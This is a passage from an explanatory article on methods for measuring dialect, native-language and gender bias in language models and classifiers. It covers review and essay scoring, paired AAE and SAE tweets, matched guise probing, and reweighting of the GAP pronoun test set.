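In this study, whether a review reports an illness corresponds to its star rating, so it would be best to compare the two spelling groups separately among reviews that report an illness and among those that don't. On a measure that weights both kinds of review equally, the scores were 90.3% for standard spelling and 91.2% for non-standard spelling, so there is still no sign of worse performance on non-standard spelling. However, Llama itself sorted the reviews into the two spelling groups. If it missed some unusual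 spellings and also misread those reviews, the errors would lower the standard group's score.

The other two checks were experiments. In the first, the team swapped the gendered words in reviews that mentioned only men or only women. Changing men to women raised accuracy from 91.4% to 91.6%, and changing women to men left it at 91.9%. In the second, replacing words such as "wife" with "girlfriend" made similarly little difference. Each review is compared with an edited copy of itself, so the restaurant or illness stays the same. But the swap mostly changes the gender of people in the story, who may not include the writer. Accuracy could also stay the same if some answers became right and others became wrong, so it would be useful to count how many individual answers changed.

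Laurence and colleagues expected the selection of reviewers to be a larger problem than the model. People with higher incomes eat out more, so a system that monitors restaurant reviews may mostly detect illness among wealthier people.

Comparisons between countries add further differences. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the UK, and used the star ratings as sentiment labels. It added 29,512 reviews from New York City as a baseline for American English.

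The location of a café does not show where its reviewer learned English, since tourists write reviews too. The Australian data cover towns with at least 10,000 residents, but the Indian data cover only cities with at least 100,000. The dataset also excludes non-English text, which may remove reviews that mix English with Hindi. If Indian and Australian reviewers use the stars differently, a model could seem less accurate on one variety just because its labels mean something else, even when the reviews being compared have equal ratings.

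Reference labels can differ even more when they are free text. *Nek Minit* (2025) tests whether models can explain sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, using 150 examples of each from BESSTIE, a benchmark for varieties of English. An Australian researcher wrote the reference explanations for the Australian texts, and an Indian researcher wrote them for the Indian texts. The American English examples and their explanations came from a different dataset. A lower score for one variety could therefore reflect harder examples or a different way of writing explanations. Having both researchers explain some of the same texts would show how much the choice of annotator matters.

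### Essays with equal human scores

Essay scoring raises the same problem, with a teacher's or examiner's score in place of the stars. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) to score essays and tested it using 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. All the writers took the same exam and answered one of eight questions, so the groups come from the same source, unlike those in the best-known test of AI-text detectors.

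Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. They placed 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17.1% of the Japanese speakers' essays. The model matched the raters' band for 57.6% of low essays, 84.9% of medium ones and 73.0% of high ones. Its overall accuracy for each group therefore depends on the group's mix of scores, as in the example of the two groups of reviewers.

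| First language | Low band | Medium band | High band | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% | 76.5% |
| Japanese | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% | 79.1% |

This time the overall figures hide a difference instead of creating one. The model seems about equally accurate for both groups, but it tended to score German speakers' essays too high and Japanese speakers' essays too low. (The figure for low German essays is based on only 15 of them.)

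The pattern extends to other languages. Within the same band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher scores than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high essays and 0.21 for low ones, on a scale that runs up to 5. Gayed found that the model did not favour speakers of the languages most common in its training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of those essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

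Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that should not affect the score, or the European writers' essays may be better within each band. The bands are broad enough to allow this; the high band, for example, includes every score from 4 to 5.

A rough calculation can show how much the second explanation might account for. If each regional group's scores followed a normal distribution that matched its shares of low, medium and high essays, the average score would be about 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian ones. The European essays would then score about 0.1 points higher on average within the medium band and about 0.2 points higher within the high band, with almost no difference in the low band.

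Random error in the human scores adds to this. When an essay from a stronger group gets a medium score, it is more likely to be a good essay that was unlucky with its raters. If *r* is the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality, essays with equal scores from groups A and B will differ in quality by about

$$(1 - r)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

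where μ_A and μ_B are the groups' average quality. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. Combining the two effects gives expected differences of roughly 0.1 points in the low band, 0.2 in the medium band and 0.25 in the high band. On these assumptions, an unbiased model could produce most of the gap in the high band, but only about half of it in the other two. The exact human scores, which the public data do not include, would allow a much better test.

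*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 5,592 essays by US school students. In separate sessions, the researchers asked it to score each essay and to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker. When it guessed correctly, its scores were further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native ones, by an average of 0.21 points on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, its scores were slightly closer for non-native writers. A measure of bias that accounts for the human score showed a significant difference only when the guess was correct. The researchers found little difference by gender and did not test for differences by race, although the data record it.

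They suggest that the bias is connected with the model's ability to recognise non-native writers. But dividing the essays by the model's guess is a form of selection. The writers it classifies correctly are probably the non-native writers whose essays contain the most signs of non-native English and the native writers whose essays contain the fewest. A model that reacts to unusual grammar, without inferring who is writing, would also produce a larger gap between these two groups.

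The guesses were not very good either. For five of the six essay questions, always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o.

The essay questions are another source of confounding. Two thirds of the non-native writers' essays were about distance learning, compared with 22% of the native writers' essays, and the model's average error varied widely between questions. The difference in questions cannot explain the whole result, because the distance-learning essays on their own show a similar pattern. The result would be easier to interpret if the comparison were between native and non-native writers who answered the same question and received the same human score, without grouping them by the model's guess.

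### When the reference labels are biased

Comparing essays with equal human scores assumes that the human scores are fair. Suppose the raters give group B's essays *b* points less than equally good essays by group A, and the model gives them *c* points less. If two essays have the same human score, the one from group B is then better by *b* points, so the model's average scores will differ by

$$\text{group B} - \text{group A} = b - c$$

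The comparison therefore measures the model's bias relative to the raters. If the raters take 0.5 points off group B's essays, a model that takes off nothing will appear to favour group B by 0.5 points. A model that copies the raters exactly will appear fair, and one that takes off 0.7 points will appear to be biased against group B by only 0.2 points.

Training on human scores makes the second case more likely. Gayed's model was trained on TOEFL essays with human scores, so his comparison could not detect a bias that the model had learned from the raters. Ignoring the effects of broad bands and random error, the model could be entirely fair only if the raters had marked the European writers in the medium band down by about a third of a point relative to the East Asian writers.

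Star ratings can be biased too, especially ratings of people. *Gender in Online Doctor Reviews* (2020) examined 154,305 Google reviews of US doctors and found that the odds of a negative review were twice as high for female doctors. If patients give women lower ratings for the same care, a classifier that predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce the bias, and comparing reviews with equal ratings will not reveal it.

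Hiding the writers' names from raters only partly solves the problem, because an essay's language can reveal its writer's background. Researchers can have raters from several backgrounds score the same essays. This shows whether scores depend on the rater's background, but it can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Researchers can also report how large the raters' bias would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, if a model gives group B 0.3 points less than group A at equal human scores, the model is unbiased only if the raters favoured group B by 0.3 points. If the raters were instead biased against group B, the model's bias is larger than 0.3 points.

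## Using pairs of texts with the same meaning

Tweets have no star rating or examiner's score, so researchers who study dialect need another way to separate how people write from what they write about. AAE and SAE tweets tend to differ in subject and amount of swearing, and SAE is often more formal. Some researchers have dealt with this by comparing tweets that share a particular word. A stricter method compares two versions of the same text, one in each dialect. This keeps the subject the same, but isolates dialect only if the versions differ in nothing else.

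### Comparing tweets that share a word

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They ran the classifiers on TwitterAAE, where Blodgett and colleagues had identified AAE-like writing from location and vocabulary. The classifiers gave almost every negative label to a larger share of the AAE-like tweets than of the white-aligned ones. For example, one classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE-like tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive.

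Individual words might explain this. The form of the N-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE-like tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. The table shows how many times as common each label was among the AAE-like tweets as among the white-aligned ones.

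| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the N-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1: sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Dataset 2: sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Dataset 3: hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Dataset 3: offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Dataset 4: harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Dataset 5: hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Dataset 5: abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

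Most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear, a few reversed, and one grew. The figures for datasets 3 and 5 need careful interpretation because those two classifiers gave nearly every tweet containing either word one of the two negative labels in the table, regardless of group. The remaining differences are mostly in which of the two labels a tweet received. For instance, the 2.73 for hate speech comes with a slightly lower rate of "abusive" labels.

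The two words also explain only a small part of the original gap. The classifier trained on dataset 3 gave a negative label to 22.2% of all the AAE-like tweets and 8.4% of the white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it gave a negative label to every tweet containing either word, those tweets would contribute at most 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 points. The other 10 or so points could come from dialect, subject, other words or a real difference in how much abuse the tweets contain, since nobody had labelled them for it. Davidson and colleagues add that TwitterAAE itself relies on word frequencies, so the words that trigger the classifiers may also have affected which tweets counted as AAE-like.

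The same word can also mean different things in different tweets. African Americans typically use this form of the N-word innocuously, so Davidson and colleagues expected a good classifier to judge it more harshly in white-aligned tweets. If they were right, a classifier that flagged both groups' tweets at the same rate would not necessarily be treating the groups equally.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tried to separate word choice from grammar. They counted how many expressions from a dictionary of AAE each text contained, then tested whether the count predicted the scores of six tools that rate toxicity or sentiment. Their controls included the parts of speech and categories of words in each text. Higher counts were repeatedly a significant predictor of worse scores, more so in tweets and YouTube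 videos than in recorded interviews.

They also give a few example pairs of sentences. When "I can't forget you" became "Cant fuhgit you", the toxicity score from one tool, Detoxify, rose from 0.03 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spelling alone can evidently have a large effect, but researchers need many pairs, rather than a few chosen examples, to find out how often this happens.

### Matched guise probing

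Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used about two thousand pairs to test what language models associate with AAE. Their method, matched guise probing, adapts a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. It works as follows:

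1. Take a text in AAE, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version, which begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each text into a prompt that asks for a description of the speaker, such as: A person who says "..." tends to be. Hofmann and colleagues used nine wordings, because small changes to a prompt can alter the results.
3. Record the probability the model assigns to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The adjectives, which include "lazy" and "intelligent", come from a series of studies of Americans' ethnic stereotypes that began in 1933.
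4. Compare the probabilities after the AAE text with those after the SAE text.

For an adjective *x*, a prompt *v* and *n* pairs, the association score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{p(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

where *t*ₐ and *t*ₛ are the AAE and SAE texts. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. A score of 0.1, for example, means that the adjective is typically about 10% more probable after the AAE text. A word that is common in general doesn't get a higher score for that reason, because its overall frequency cancels out in the ratio.

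The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned Black people explicitly, the top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The team also asked the models to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% with AAE tweets and 62.1% with SAE tweets.

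These results combine two designs. One used 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE versions, which Groenwold and colleagues had published in 2020. The other used unrelated AAE and SAE tweets from TwitterAAE. Hofmann and colleagues consider the pairs more rigorous and the unrelated tweets more realistic, because what people write about varies with dialect in real life. Their results for three kinds of decision show how much the choice matters:

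| Decision | AAE, paired | SAE, paired | Gap | AAE, unrelated | SAE, unrelated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 | 70.9% | 68.2% | 2.7 |
| Sentence to death | 27.3% | 24.3% | 3.0 | 28.4% | 19.9% | 8.5 |
| Classify as low IQ | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 10.8 |

All six gaps disadvantage AAE, which is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but their sizes are much less certain. With unrelated tweets, the gap for convictions is less than a third as large as with pairs, while the gap for death sentences is nearly three times as large. Most of the change for both decisions comes from the SAE texts. Rewritten SAE tweets led to fewer convictions than natural ones, but more death sentences.

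The results for adjectives were similar. Scores from the two designs correlated at 0.83 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa and 0.70 for T5, but only at 0.19 for GPT-3.5, the newest model in that comparison. GPT-3.5 strongly associated AAE with words such as "musical" and "artistic" when tested with pairs, but not when tested with unrelated tweets.

Part of the disagreement about adjectives may come from the arithmetic. Unrelated tweets have no partner to be compared with, so Hofmann and colleagues added up the probabilities within each dialect before taking the ratio:

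$$q(x) = \log\frac{\sum_i p(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{\sum_i p(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

The second formula gives more weight to texts that make the adjective very probable. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 4% after one AAE text and 1% after its SAE partner. In a second pair, the probabilities are 0.1% after the AAE text and 0.4% after the SAE text. The first formula gives a score of zero, because the fourfold increase and the fourfold decrease cancel out. The second gives log(4.1/1.4), or about 1.07. A researcher who wants to compare the two designs should therefore apply the second formula to both.

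### Is it really the dialect?

Models might react the same way to any dialect, or to any text that looks wrong. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured stereotype strength, the average association score of the adjectives Americans most often chose for Black people in 1933 minus the average for all other adjectives. It was 0.097 for the paired tweets.

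To test the first explanation, Hofmann and colleagues used short stories that a program had converted from SAE into three other varieties. The strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the last was not significantly different from zero. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and they point out that stereotypes of Appalachians overlap with those of African Americans.

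For the second, they damaged SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing letters and words. The strength was 0.048, about half that of real AAE, although the damaged text was much harder for the models to predict. So AAE has an effect beyond that of errors in general, but reactions to irregular text could still account for a substantial part of the total. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the effects also overlap because some of the random damage resembles AAE, for instance by dropping the "g" from "-ing".

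The best evidence comes from very short constructed pairs that differ in a single feature and so, unlike the tweets, don't differ in subject or swearing. Using "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be drinking" instead of "she's usually drinking", had a strength of 0.111. Leaving out "is" or "are" had a strength of 0.058, and leaving the "-s" off "she sings" only 0.013. An invented error not part of AAE, "he am going", had no significant effect.

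### What is wrong with the paired tweets

Hofmann and colleagues argue that any difference in a model's predictions must come from the contrast between AAE and SAE, because the model receives no other information. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) object that the pairs also differ in formality and swearing.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the SAE versions. Their instructions described SAE as the language of formal settings such as professional communication. The workers had to replace abbreviations such as "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. This tidying could make a message's writer seem more educated regardless of dialect.

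The workers also made changes nobody had asked for. They were supposed to keep all swear words except the N-word, but Harvey and colleagues found that the AAE original contained more swear words than its SAE version in over 10% of pairs, even without counting the N-word. Some workers also expanded contractions, so that "don't" became "do not". In one pair, the original is an angry tweet about men who "can not take pain" that ends by telling them to "die real slow", while the SAE version ends with a friendly "What do you think?"

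Some versions are mistranslations. For example, Hofmann and colleagues print "I'm finna go to sleep", where "finna" means "about to", but the SAE version has "finally going to sleep".

A rough calculation limits how much the swearing could explain. If about 10% of the pairs differ in swearing, the conviction rate within those pairs would have to differ by about 85 percentage points to produce the whole 8.5-point gap in convictions, which is implausible. A difference of 30 points within those pairs would be enough to produce the 3-point gap in death sentences, so swearing could matter more there. Researchers could settle this by dropping the affected pairs and repeating the analysis on the remaining 1,800 or so.

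Formality is a bigger problem because the instructions applied to every pair, so there is no unaffected subset to check against. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with ordinary tweets from the rest of TwitterAAE, which are probably just as informal. That solves the formality problem but brings back differences in subject. Hofmann and colleagues did essentially the same thing when they compared unrelated tweets.

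Neither comparison is clearly better. Pairs of texts with the same meaning suit a question about style if the pairs are repaired, while unrelated tweets are closer to a question about results. People who speak both AAE and SAE could improve the pairs by rewriting the AAE tweets in casual SAE, keeping the abbreviations, emoticons and swearing.

### Converting text by rule

A program can avoid careless rewriting by changing only specified features. Multi-VALUE, the best-known tool of this kind, inserts grammatical features of another variety of English into Standard American English (SAE) text. Its rules come from a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in about 50 varieties. Harvey and colleagues explain that the program always inserts a feature that is obligatory in the chosen dialect, but inserts a rare one only 30% of the time. The tool's developers had speakers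 of several dialects check whether the output was grammatical.

Harvey and colleagues used texts with the same meaning to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They converted a set of customer questions into five dialects, then made each version progressively less formal by removing capital letters and punctuation and adding typing errors. This let them examine formality and dialect separately. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to the same questions in SAE.

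They could also trace many of the errors to a missing "is". When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases. Without the verb, it was wrong in 25 of 36, usually because it searched for other products instead of answering. The difference is far too large to dismiss, but these 144 prompts are probably versions of only six questions, so the exact error rates may not apply to other questions.

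Converted text leaves out much of what makes real AAE recognisable, because the program changes grammar and some spelling but not vocabulary. The amount it changes also varies between dialects. The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English that are at least occasionally used, but only 32 for Chicano English. Many of Harvey and colleagues' Chicano English questions came out identical to the SAE originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the team discarded them and tried again. A smaller gap for Chicano English might therefore mean only that the program changed less of the text.

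This may be one reason why Hofmann and colleagues found a stereotype strength of 0.097 with paired tweets but 0.029 with converted stories, using the same three families of models. The tweets may have contained more AAE features per sentence, or the swearing and formality may have inflated the result. The two figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The number of features clearly matters, though, because in another test GPT-3.5's stereotype strength was 0.072 for sentences with one AAE feature and 0.174 for sentences with at least three.

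Harvey and colleagues also caution against treating a program's output as real people's speech. A gap found with Multi-VALUE is evidence of bias against text written in AAE, but weaker evidence about how a model treats Black Americans.

### Wikipedia articles in German dialects

Encyclopedia articles avoid most of the problems with swearing and casual spelling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

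They showed ten models each pair as the work of two writers and asked which writer each of ten adjectives suited better. Half of the adjectives described a trait that people associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and half described its opposite. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{D_{\text{trait}}}{D_{\text{all}}} + \frac{S_{\text{opposite}}}{S_{\text{all}}} - 1$$

where *D* counts the adjectives the model gave to the dialect writer and *S* counts those it gave to the standard German writer. If the dialect writer receives four of the five words for "uneducated" and one of the five for "educated", the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. Zero means no association, and 1 means that every adjective went to the expected writer.

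GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", which shows a very consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. The model had to choose one of the two writers for every adjective, so a slight but consistent preference would also produce a score of 1. Matched guise probing would distinguish a slight preference from a strong one because it measures probabilities.

To check whether the models were reacting to errors, Bui and colleagues damaged about half of the words in the standard German texts. For every trait except friendliness, the bias against real dialect was stronger than the bias against damaged text, although the difference was not significant for some models and traits. This extends the earlier result for AAE to another language and to newer models.

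They also compared topics and found nearly identical bias scores, around 0.50, for articles on biography and geography. Both articles in a pair have the same subject, so topic could not have created the gap, but the effect of dialect could still have depended on the topic. It apparently does not, at least among encyclopedia articles, which are a narrow selection of what people write.

The pairs still differ in authorship. People wrote the dialect articles, whereas a language model wrote the first draft of the standard German ones. If models favour the polished style of machine-written text, the bias score would include that preference. The dialect writers are also unusual, since people mostly speak these dialects and rarely write them. The models often described these writers as linguists.

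### Reasoning problems with known answers

The designs described so far mostly measure what models associate with a writer. ReDial, a benchmark from 2025, instead measures models' errors on problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in the original SAE and in an AAE version written by people. Both versions should have the same correct answer, so any difference in accuracy is easy to interpret if the rewriting did not change the problem.

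In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested newer models on a corrected version with 1,200 problems. All eight models were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate in AAE than in SAE, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the SAE problems and 88.0% of the AAE ones, so it made 37 more errors in AAE, an increase of about a third. The pattern did not hold for every type of problem. For example, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model solved 74.7% of the planning problems in AAE but 68.9% in SAE.

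Measuring gaps this small requires very accurate pairs. If careless rewriting had made 3.4% of the AAE problems unsolvable, GPT-5.5's accuracy would have fallen by 0.034 × 91.1, or 3.1 points, which is the entire gap. Yang found that a search-and-replace error in ReDial had turned a question about a number in a "sequence" into one about a number in a "python_function", and that several problems appeared twice. Yang corrected these mistakes and many smaller inconsistencies in spelling and punctuation.

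The corrections could themselves have created differences between paired texts. Where ReDial and the original benchmarks disagreed, Yang used the original wording, which exists only in SAE. So in some pairs, the SAE text may now be cleaner than the text the AAE version was based on.

Still, unsolvable problems are unlikely to explain the results for every model. They would lower weaker models' scores by less, because those models would have got many of the same problems wrong anyway. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 55.9% of the SAE problems, so it should have lost only about 1.9 points if 3.4% of the AAE problems were unsolvable, but it lost 5.7. Yang also found that AAE lowered the accuracy of nine smaller models by 3.09 points on average, while translation into other languages or random changes to letters lowered it by at most 1.23.

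ReDial and the paired tweets have opposite designs, since people rewrote the problems from SAE into AAE and the tweets from AAE into SAE. Combining the two directions could remove some of the effect of rewriting. Let δ be the effect of AAE on the model's output and *r* the effect of having been rewritten. Then

$$\text{gap with AAE originals} = \delta - r$$

$$\text{gap with SAE originals} = \delta + r$$

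The average of the two is δ. This requires the same kind of text and the same task in both directions, so ReDial cannot be averaged with the tweets. It also assumes that rewriting has the same effect in both directions, which is doubtful if writers become more formal in SAE and exaggerate the dialect in AAE.

### Measuring similarity by machine

Reading thousands of pairs is slow, so researchers often use an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compare two lists, *x* and *y*, by their cosine similarity:

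$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. Yang found averages of 0.92 for the paired tweets and above 0.98 for stories converted by Multi-VALUE. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so the pairs have related meanings.

For the tweets, however, a score of 0.92 is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems. When Yang replaced 5% of the characters in SAE tweets at random, the results were more similar to the originals, at 0.956, so people had changed the tweets more than a few typing errors would. The converted stories score higher partly because the program leaves most words alone, and a sentence it doesn't change at all scores exactly 1.

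An average can also hide poorly matched pairs. If 90% of the pairs scored 0.95 and the rest only 0.65, the average would still be 0.92. Even a high score for one pair does not rule out a difference that affects the output of the model under study. A rude message and a polite one can contain the same request, and changing one number in a long mathematics problem alters few of its words but may change the answer. Yang therefore uses the similarity scores only to reduce concern about gross differences in meaning.

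### Checking a set of pairs before use

Researchers can find most of these faults before they run the model. It is important to decide which pairs to exclude at that stage, since someone who has already seen the outputs may be tempted to drop the pairs that weaken the result. A thorough check would include these steps:

1. Count the swear words, slurs, abbreviations, emoticons, contractions, punctuation marks and total words in both versions. Random differences do little harm, but a feature that is consistently more common in one dialect can create a gap.
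2. Count the dialect features in each pair and remove pairs in which nothing changed. If the study compares several dialects, report how many features each text contains on average.
3. Ask people who speak both varieties to read a random sample without knowing what the study expects to find. They should judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, have the same tone, and sound like something a person would write. If they find no faults in 300 pairs, the true share of faulty pairs is probably below 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence).
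4. Use an embedding model to find the least similar pairs and read those as well. Compare names, numbers and negations directly, because similarity scores may miss changes to them.
5. If the task has correct answers, have someone solve both versions. Once the results are in, reread every problem that most models solved in SAE but not in AAE, along with a sample of the reverse cases so that the corrections don't favour one side.
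6. Give some SAE texts to the same rewriters with the same instructions about punctuation, abbreviations and tone, but without changing the dialect. Running the model on the originals and the rewritten versions shows how much of the gap tidying alone can produce. If tidied SAE tweets lead to 4 percentage points fewer convictions than the originals, a gap of 8.5 points between AAE tweets and their tidied SAE versions would suggest a dialect effect of about 4.5.

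## Weighting an unbalanced test set

Researchers can't always write a second version of every text, because many texts describe real people and events, and changing someone's gender may make them false. They can instead keep the texts as they are and change how much each one counts in the average. The best-documented case is GAP, a test of whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs first tested on it are obsolete, but the weighting method works for any test set in which one group's texts are harder.

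### Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) took passages from Wikipedia that contain a pronoun and at least two names it could refer to. For example, in "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", "her" refers to Kathleen. The test set has 2,000 passages, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. The bias score is a program's performance on the feminine passages divided by its performance on the masculine ones, so a score of 1 means equal performance.

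The team's search found nine masculine passages for every feminine one, so they sampled the feminine ones more heavily to get equal numbers. They noticed that many of the feminine passages were about characters in films and television. In many feminine passages, both candidate names belonged to the same woman, for example a stage name and a married name. The team removed those passages, then removed masculine ones to restore the balance. Balancing the numbers this way does not make the two halves equally difficult.

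Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the test set by hand. The feminine passages contain 6.30 names on average and the masculine ones 5.55. The right answer also tends to be further from the pronoun in feminine passages. If names are numbered by distance from the pronoun, starting at 1 for the nearest, the right answer averages 2.32 in feminine passages and 1.86 in masculine ones. A program that makes more mistakes when there are extra names would therefore do worse on the feminine passages even if gender had no effect on its answers.

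### A guesser that cannot be biased

A placebo test shows how much these differences could matter. It applies the whole procedure to a case where the true gap is zero, so any gap it finds must come from the data or the method. Here the placebo is a program that picks one of the names at random. It can't be biased, because it never reads the passage. With *k* names its chance of being right is 1/*k*, so it is less accurate when there are more names.

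Kocijan and colleagues ran this guesser 10,000 times and averaged the results. Its accuracy on feminine passages was 0.849 times its accuracy on masculine ones, or roughly 21% versus 24%. A second guesser, which always picks the name nearest the pronoun, had a ratio of 0.776 (about 36% versus 46%). A third, which always picks the third-nearest name, had a ratio of 1.347, because the right answer is the third-nearest name more often in feminine passages. The same imbalance can therefore create a gap in either direction, depending on how a program chooses its answers.

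Webster and colleagues had already noticed the problem. Their own random guesser scored 0.90 when it chose among all the names their software detected, but 1.06 when it chose only between the two marked candidates, so they concluded that feminine passages probably contained more distracting names. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes GAP's masculine and feminine passages as comparable in difficulty and as effectively minimal pairs, meaning texts that differ in little except gender. The guessers' scores are hard to reconcile with that description.

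The ratios of 0.849, 0.776 and 1.347 use plain accuracy. GAP's original score adds a penalty for a wrong answer, but only if that answer is one of the marked candidates. In the prison example, a program that answers "Theresa" would get this penalty and one that answers "Myra" would not, though both are equally wrong. Kocijan and colleagues switched to accuracy to remove this source of noise, and also dropped the passages in which neither marked candidate is the right answer, about a tenth of the total.

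### Choosing the weights

The method gives each passage *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and a group's accuracy becomes a weighted average. Let *A* and *B* be the masculine and feminine passages, *n* the total number of passages, and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on the sets of passages that share a feature the researcher wants to balance. For GAP, these are the passages with exactly two names, exactly three names and so on, and the passages in which the right answer is the nearest name, the second nearest and so on. The weights have to satisfy three conditions:

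$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i = \sum_{i \in B} w_i = \frac{n}{2}$$

$$\sum_{i \in A \cap S_j} w_i = \sum_{i \in B \cap S_j} w_i \quad \text{for every } j$$

$$w_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first constraint gives both genders the same total weight. The second gives each feature the same weight in both genders, so passages with six names, for example, make up the same share of the masculine and feminine scores. The third rules out negative weights, which would reward a program for wrong answers.

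Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, and some of them do damage. If a few passages receive very large weights, anything unusual about those passages will dominate the result. Take any set *C* of passages, such as those a program answers correctly or those about sport. Weighting changes the share of the masculine score that depends on *C* by

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i \in C \cap A}\left(w_i - \frac{n}{2|A|}\right)$$

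where |*A*| is the number of masculine passages and *n*/(2|*A*|) is their average weight. The researcher doesn't know which sets matter, so Kocijan and colleagues consider the worst case. For a set of *k* passages, the change is largest when the set consists of the *k* passages with the largest weights or the *k* with the smallest. Adding up these worst cases for every possible *k* and simplifying gives the quantity to minimise:

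$$\sum_{\substack{i,j \in A \\ i > j}} \max(w_i, w_j) + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in B \\ i > j}} \max(w_i, w_j)$$

Minimising the larger weight in every pair is the same as minimising the differences between weights, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and the weights of each gender have a fixed total. The method therefore makes the weights as equal as possible while still balancing the listed features.

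The problem can be solved as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints must all be linear. The maximum of two weights isn't linear, so Kocijan and colleagues introduce a variable *m*ᵢⱼ for each pair and require it to be at least as large as both weights. Minimising the sum of these variables makes each one equal to the larger of its two weights. With about 900 passages per gender, there are roughly 800,000 such variables.

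### A worked example

Suppose a test set has only eight passages, each with either two names or four.

| | Two names | Four names | Random guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine passages | 3 | 1 | 43.75% |
| Feminine passages | 1 | 3 | 31.25% |

The guesser is right half the time with two names and a quarter of the time with four, so its ratio is 31.25/43.75, or 0.71. To balance the set, the weights of each gender must add up to 4, and the two-name passages must have the same total weight *T* in both. Here are three of the possible solutions, with the two-name passages listed first:

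| *T* | Masculine weights | Feminine weights | Sum of pairwise maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 2 | 2, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 + 10 = 16 |
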